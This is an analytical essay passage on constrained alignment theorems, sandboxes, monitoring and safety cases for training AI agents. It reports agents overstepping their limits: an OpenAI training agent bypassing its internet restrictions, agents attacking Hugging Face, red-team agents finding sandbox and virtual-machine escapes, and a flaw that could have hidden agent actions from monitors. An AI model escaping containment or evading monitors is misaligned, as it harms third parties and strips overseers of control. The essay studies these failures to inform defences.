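With α = 0.1 and an excess of 2, a weight of 1 rises by 22 per cent, but a weight of 0.1 rises by only 2 per cent. The weight therefore recovers slowly after a long harmless period.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) allows negative costs, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0, and a model answers 95 per cent of prompts at a cost of −1 and the rest at a cost of 10. The average is −0.45, so the model meets the limit even though one response in 20 is seriously harmful.

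### What later fine-tuning methods guarantee

Most later theorems cover only the finished model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with a chosen probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a changing weight, and its theorem bounds the violation at an optimal solution. The primal-dual DPO paper claims convergence, which also does not guarantee that models produced earlier in training meet the limit.

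Other methods change the constraint or avoid exploration. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes under a chance constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which uses supervised learning. Its own method, LARA, balances reward and cost during text generation without changing the language model. This means there are no updated models to keep safe during training, but LARA's responses could still be harmful.

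The exception is Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They adapted Ni and Kamgarpour's logarithmic barrier method to human feedback, and their theorem covers every model that generates text during training. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, repeats three steps:

1. The current model generates responses, and evaluators say whether each one is harmless enough. If 73 per cent say yes, the estimated safety margin for that response is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The algorithm averages these estimates and subtracts an allowance for error.
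2. The algorithm shifts the model's parameters slightly in many random directions. Each shifted model answers with the same random numbers as the original, so the two responses are identical until the shift changes a token. Evaluators compare the responses, which shows how each shift affects helpfulness and harm.
3. The algorithm combines these comparisons into a barrier gradient and takes a step that uses up at most half of the remaining safety margin.

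The shifted models matter because evaluators read their responses too. With high probability, all of the models stay within the limit. Like Ni and Kamgarpour's proof, the theorem requires a feasible starting model, smoothness and a way back from the limit. It also requires evaluators to answer with probabilities that follow a known formula.

The number of judgements grows as 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷, where ε is the permitted loss of reward and d is the number of trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading term, 1/ε⁸, doesn't depend on d, but it is larger than the second term only if ε is below 1/d⁵. With eight parameters and ε = 0.1, the first term is 100 million and the second is about 330 billion, ignoring constants. With a million parameters and the same ε, the second term is 10³⁷.

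Chen and colleagues tested ZO-LBPG on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but they froze the model and trained only an adapter with eight parameters. Other networks simulated 256 evaluators for each question. Over 300 updates, the simulated evaluators made about 157 million judgements. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 50 years of continuous work.

| | ZO-LBPG | Primal-dual method |
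|---|---|---|
| Models over the limit during training | 0 | 43.5% |
| Worst estimated safety margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

These results suggest that the design works when evaluators behave as assumed, but they don't confirm the theorem. Chen and colleagues also tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with six states. For a 95 per cent guarantee over the whole run, the proof's allowance for error would have to be more than 90. The safety margin in that problem cannot exceed 4, so the algorithm must have used a smaller allowance.

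### From text to tools

If a language model only produces text, the developer can delete any bad responses it produces during training. Chen and colleagues reply that people may read the responses and that developers may release an intermediate model. However, a developer can test a model before releasing it. If costs lie between −1 and 1, about 600 sampled responses, which nobody outside the company has to see, are enough to estimate the average cost to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

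An agent with tools can run programs, open websites and send messages, so testing it means letting it act. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run was working on a search task without access to the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent got around the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

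OpenAI noted that the reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly. As in the primal-dual method, the penalty could discourage repeat violations but could not prevent the first one.

The response was also slower than planned. The run did not stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's rules from August, staff were expected to pause a run over a likely serious violation unless they could rule it out within 30 minutes.

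This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In July, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and tightened its security. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the tighter security had not been enough.

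### What the theorems would need

| Ingredient | Training on text | Training agents with tools |
|---|---|---|
| A correct cost | Learned from people's judgements of the text | Has to cover effects on other people's systems, which the developer may never see |
| A safe baseline | A cautious starting model, or a refusal to answer | Doing nothing, which is usually safe before a task but not always in the middle of one |
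| Known or calibrated dynamics | Exact, because each token is simply added to the text | Available only in an environment that the developer fully controls |
| A valid filter | The developer can check or delete responses | A sandbox, if somebody can prove that it holds |

The baseline is less useful for agents than for robots. An agent that deletes the old copy of a database and stops before writing the new one may do more harm than one that finishes. Even a perfectly safe baseline doesn't allow much exploration if the worst outcome is very bad. If the wheeled robot's worst possible cost were a billion instead of 1,000, it could run an arbitrary policy in only one episode in 100 million, instead of about one in 100. Nobody knows the worst possible cost for an agent with internet access.

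The dynamics are even harder, because the next state on the live internet depends on other companies' software, its undiscovered flaws, and how people respond. Each policy update would also require a new calibration.

### Is a sandbox a safety filter?

A sandbox is a software environment that limits what a program can reach. If it blocks every forbidden request, it works as a filter that replaces unsafe actions with doing nothing. The safe set contains the states in which nothing outside the sandbox has changed and all the restrictions are intact. The restrictions must be intact because an agent could weaken one now and take a forbidden action later, much as the car could pass its last safe braking point before it crashes.

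A proof would have to establish four things:

- The model of the sandbox includes every connection to the outside, including those for logging and authentication.
- No sequence of permitted actions can remove or weaken a restriction.
- The software and its settings match the design in the proof.
- Staying inside is enough for safety, even though people read the agent's output and the trained model eventually leaves the sandbox.

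The third condition failed in September, when the agent used a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet, much as the braking filter assumed working brakes.

Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the sandbox. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. They also found ways out of the virtual machines that isolate programs from the underlying computer. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use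 while hiding from its monitors.

These attacks helped remove real weaknesses, but they don't prove that there is no way out, only that those attackers didn't find one in the time they had. Training is supposed to produce a more capable model, which might find one. OpenAI has therefore reserved computing power for continuous testing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI combines containment with monitoring and other layers, and relies on containment and monitoring most during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail in one run out of 1,000, both would fail in one run out of a million if the failures are independent, but in one out of 1,000 if the same flaw disables both. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal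 system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a theorem, a safety case can combine proofs, tests and expert judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear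 power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines under alignment, containment and monitoring:

- Developers should check training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and measure whether the model recognises when someone is testing it.
- They should attack the sandbox repeatedly, using versions of the model from the training run itself.
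- They should store records of the agent's actions where nobody can alter them, and a monitor should be able to pause a run automatically.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model. They contain no numerical budget or confidence level, so nobody can derive a bound on harm from them. They do address practical failures that the theorems leave out, such as a run that fails to stop after an alarm.

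In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought that full implementation would be a large improvement, but not enough of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted attempted violations to count as incidents even when the safeguards stop them. He also quoted Sean Heelan's demand that companies train only if they can guarantee no interference with public infrastructure or other businesses, which is a statewise constraint in the terms used for robots. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage were bounded and OpenAI could pay for it. His condition is closer to an expected-cost constraint, but it again depends on knowing the worst cost.

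Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases can work at all for such systems. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first decide what belongs to the system and under which conditions it will operate, and that they usually focus on intended rather than adversarial use. Long doubts that these methods transfer easily to advanced AI. In the September incident, for example, the agent itself was probing the boundary that the safety case treated as fixed.

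In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover also objects that blocking only dangerous deployments leaves other risks, such as theft of a company's methods. Safety cases for training address part of the second objection because they apply before deployment, but they don't address the first. Westover would prefer rules that are easier to check, such as a six-month delay before companies may use new models for AI research.

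The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself. It plans to work with companies to develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not intend to impose requirements.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a higher standard, under which developers would have to show with high confidence that any system above some level of risk or capability is safe. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. They argue that this approach could plausibly produce such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive.

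The three parts correspond closely to the dynamics, the cost and the proof in safe reinforcement learning, and they raise the same difficulties on a larger scale. Verification was already difficult for small networks and for a cart with four state variables. A world model for an agent on the open internet would have to include other companies' software and the people who use it. Long's and Westover's objections about safety cases also apply here, because a proof is only as good as its world model and specification.

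The proposal looks more realistic if the verifier tries to prove only that no program can leave a particular sandbox. The verifier could then treat the language model as a program that may do anything, and would not need to analyse billions of parameters or define harm in general. The developer would have to keep the sandbox simple enough to verify, with few connections and fixed settings, and the agent could not learn from the live internet. OpenAI has already accepted that last restriction for its frontier training runs, where agents use a stored copy of the web.
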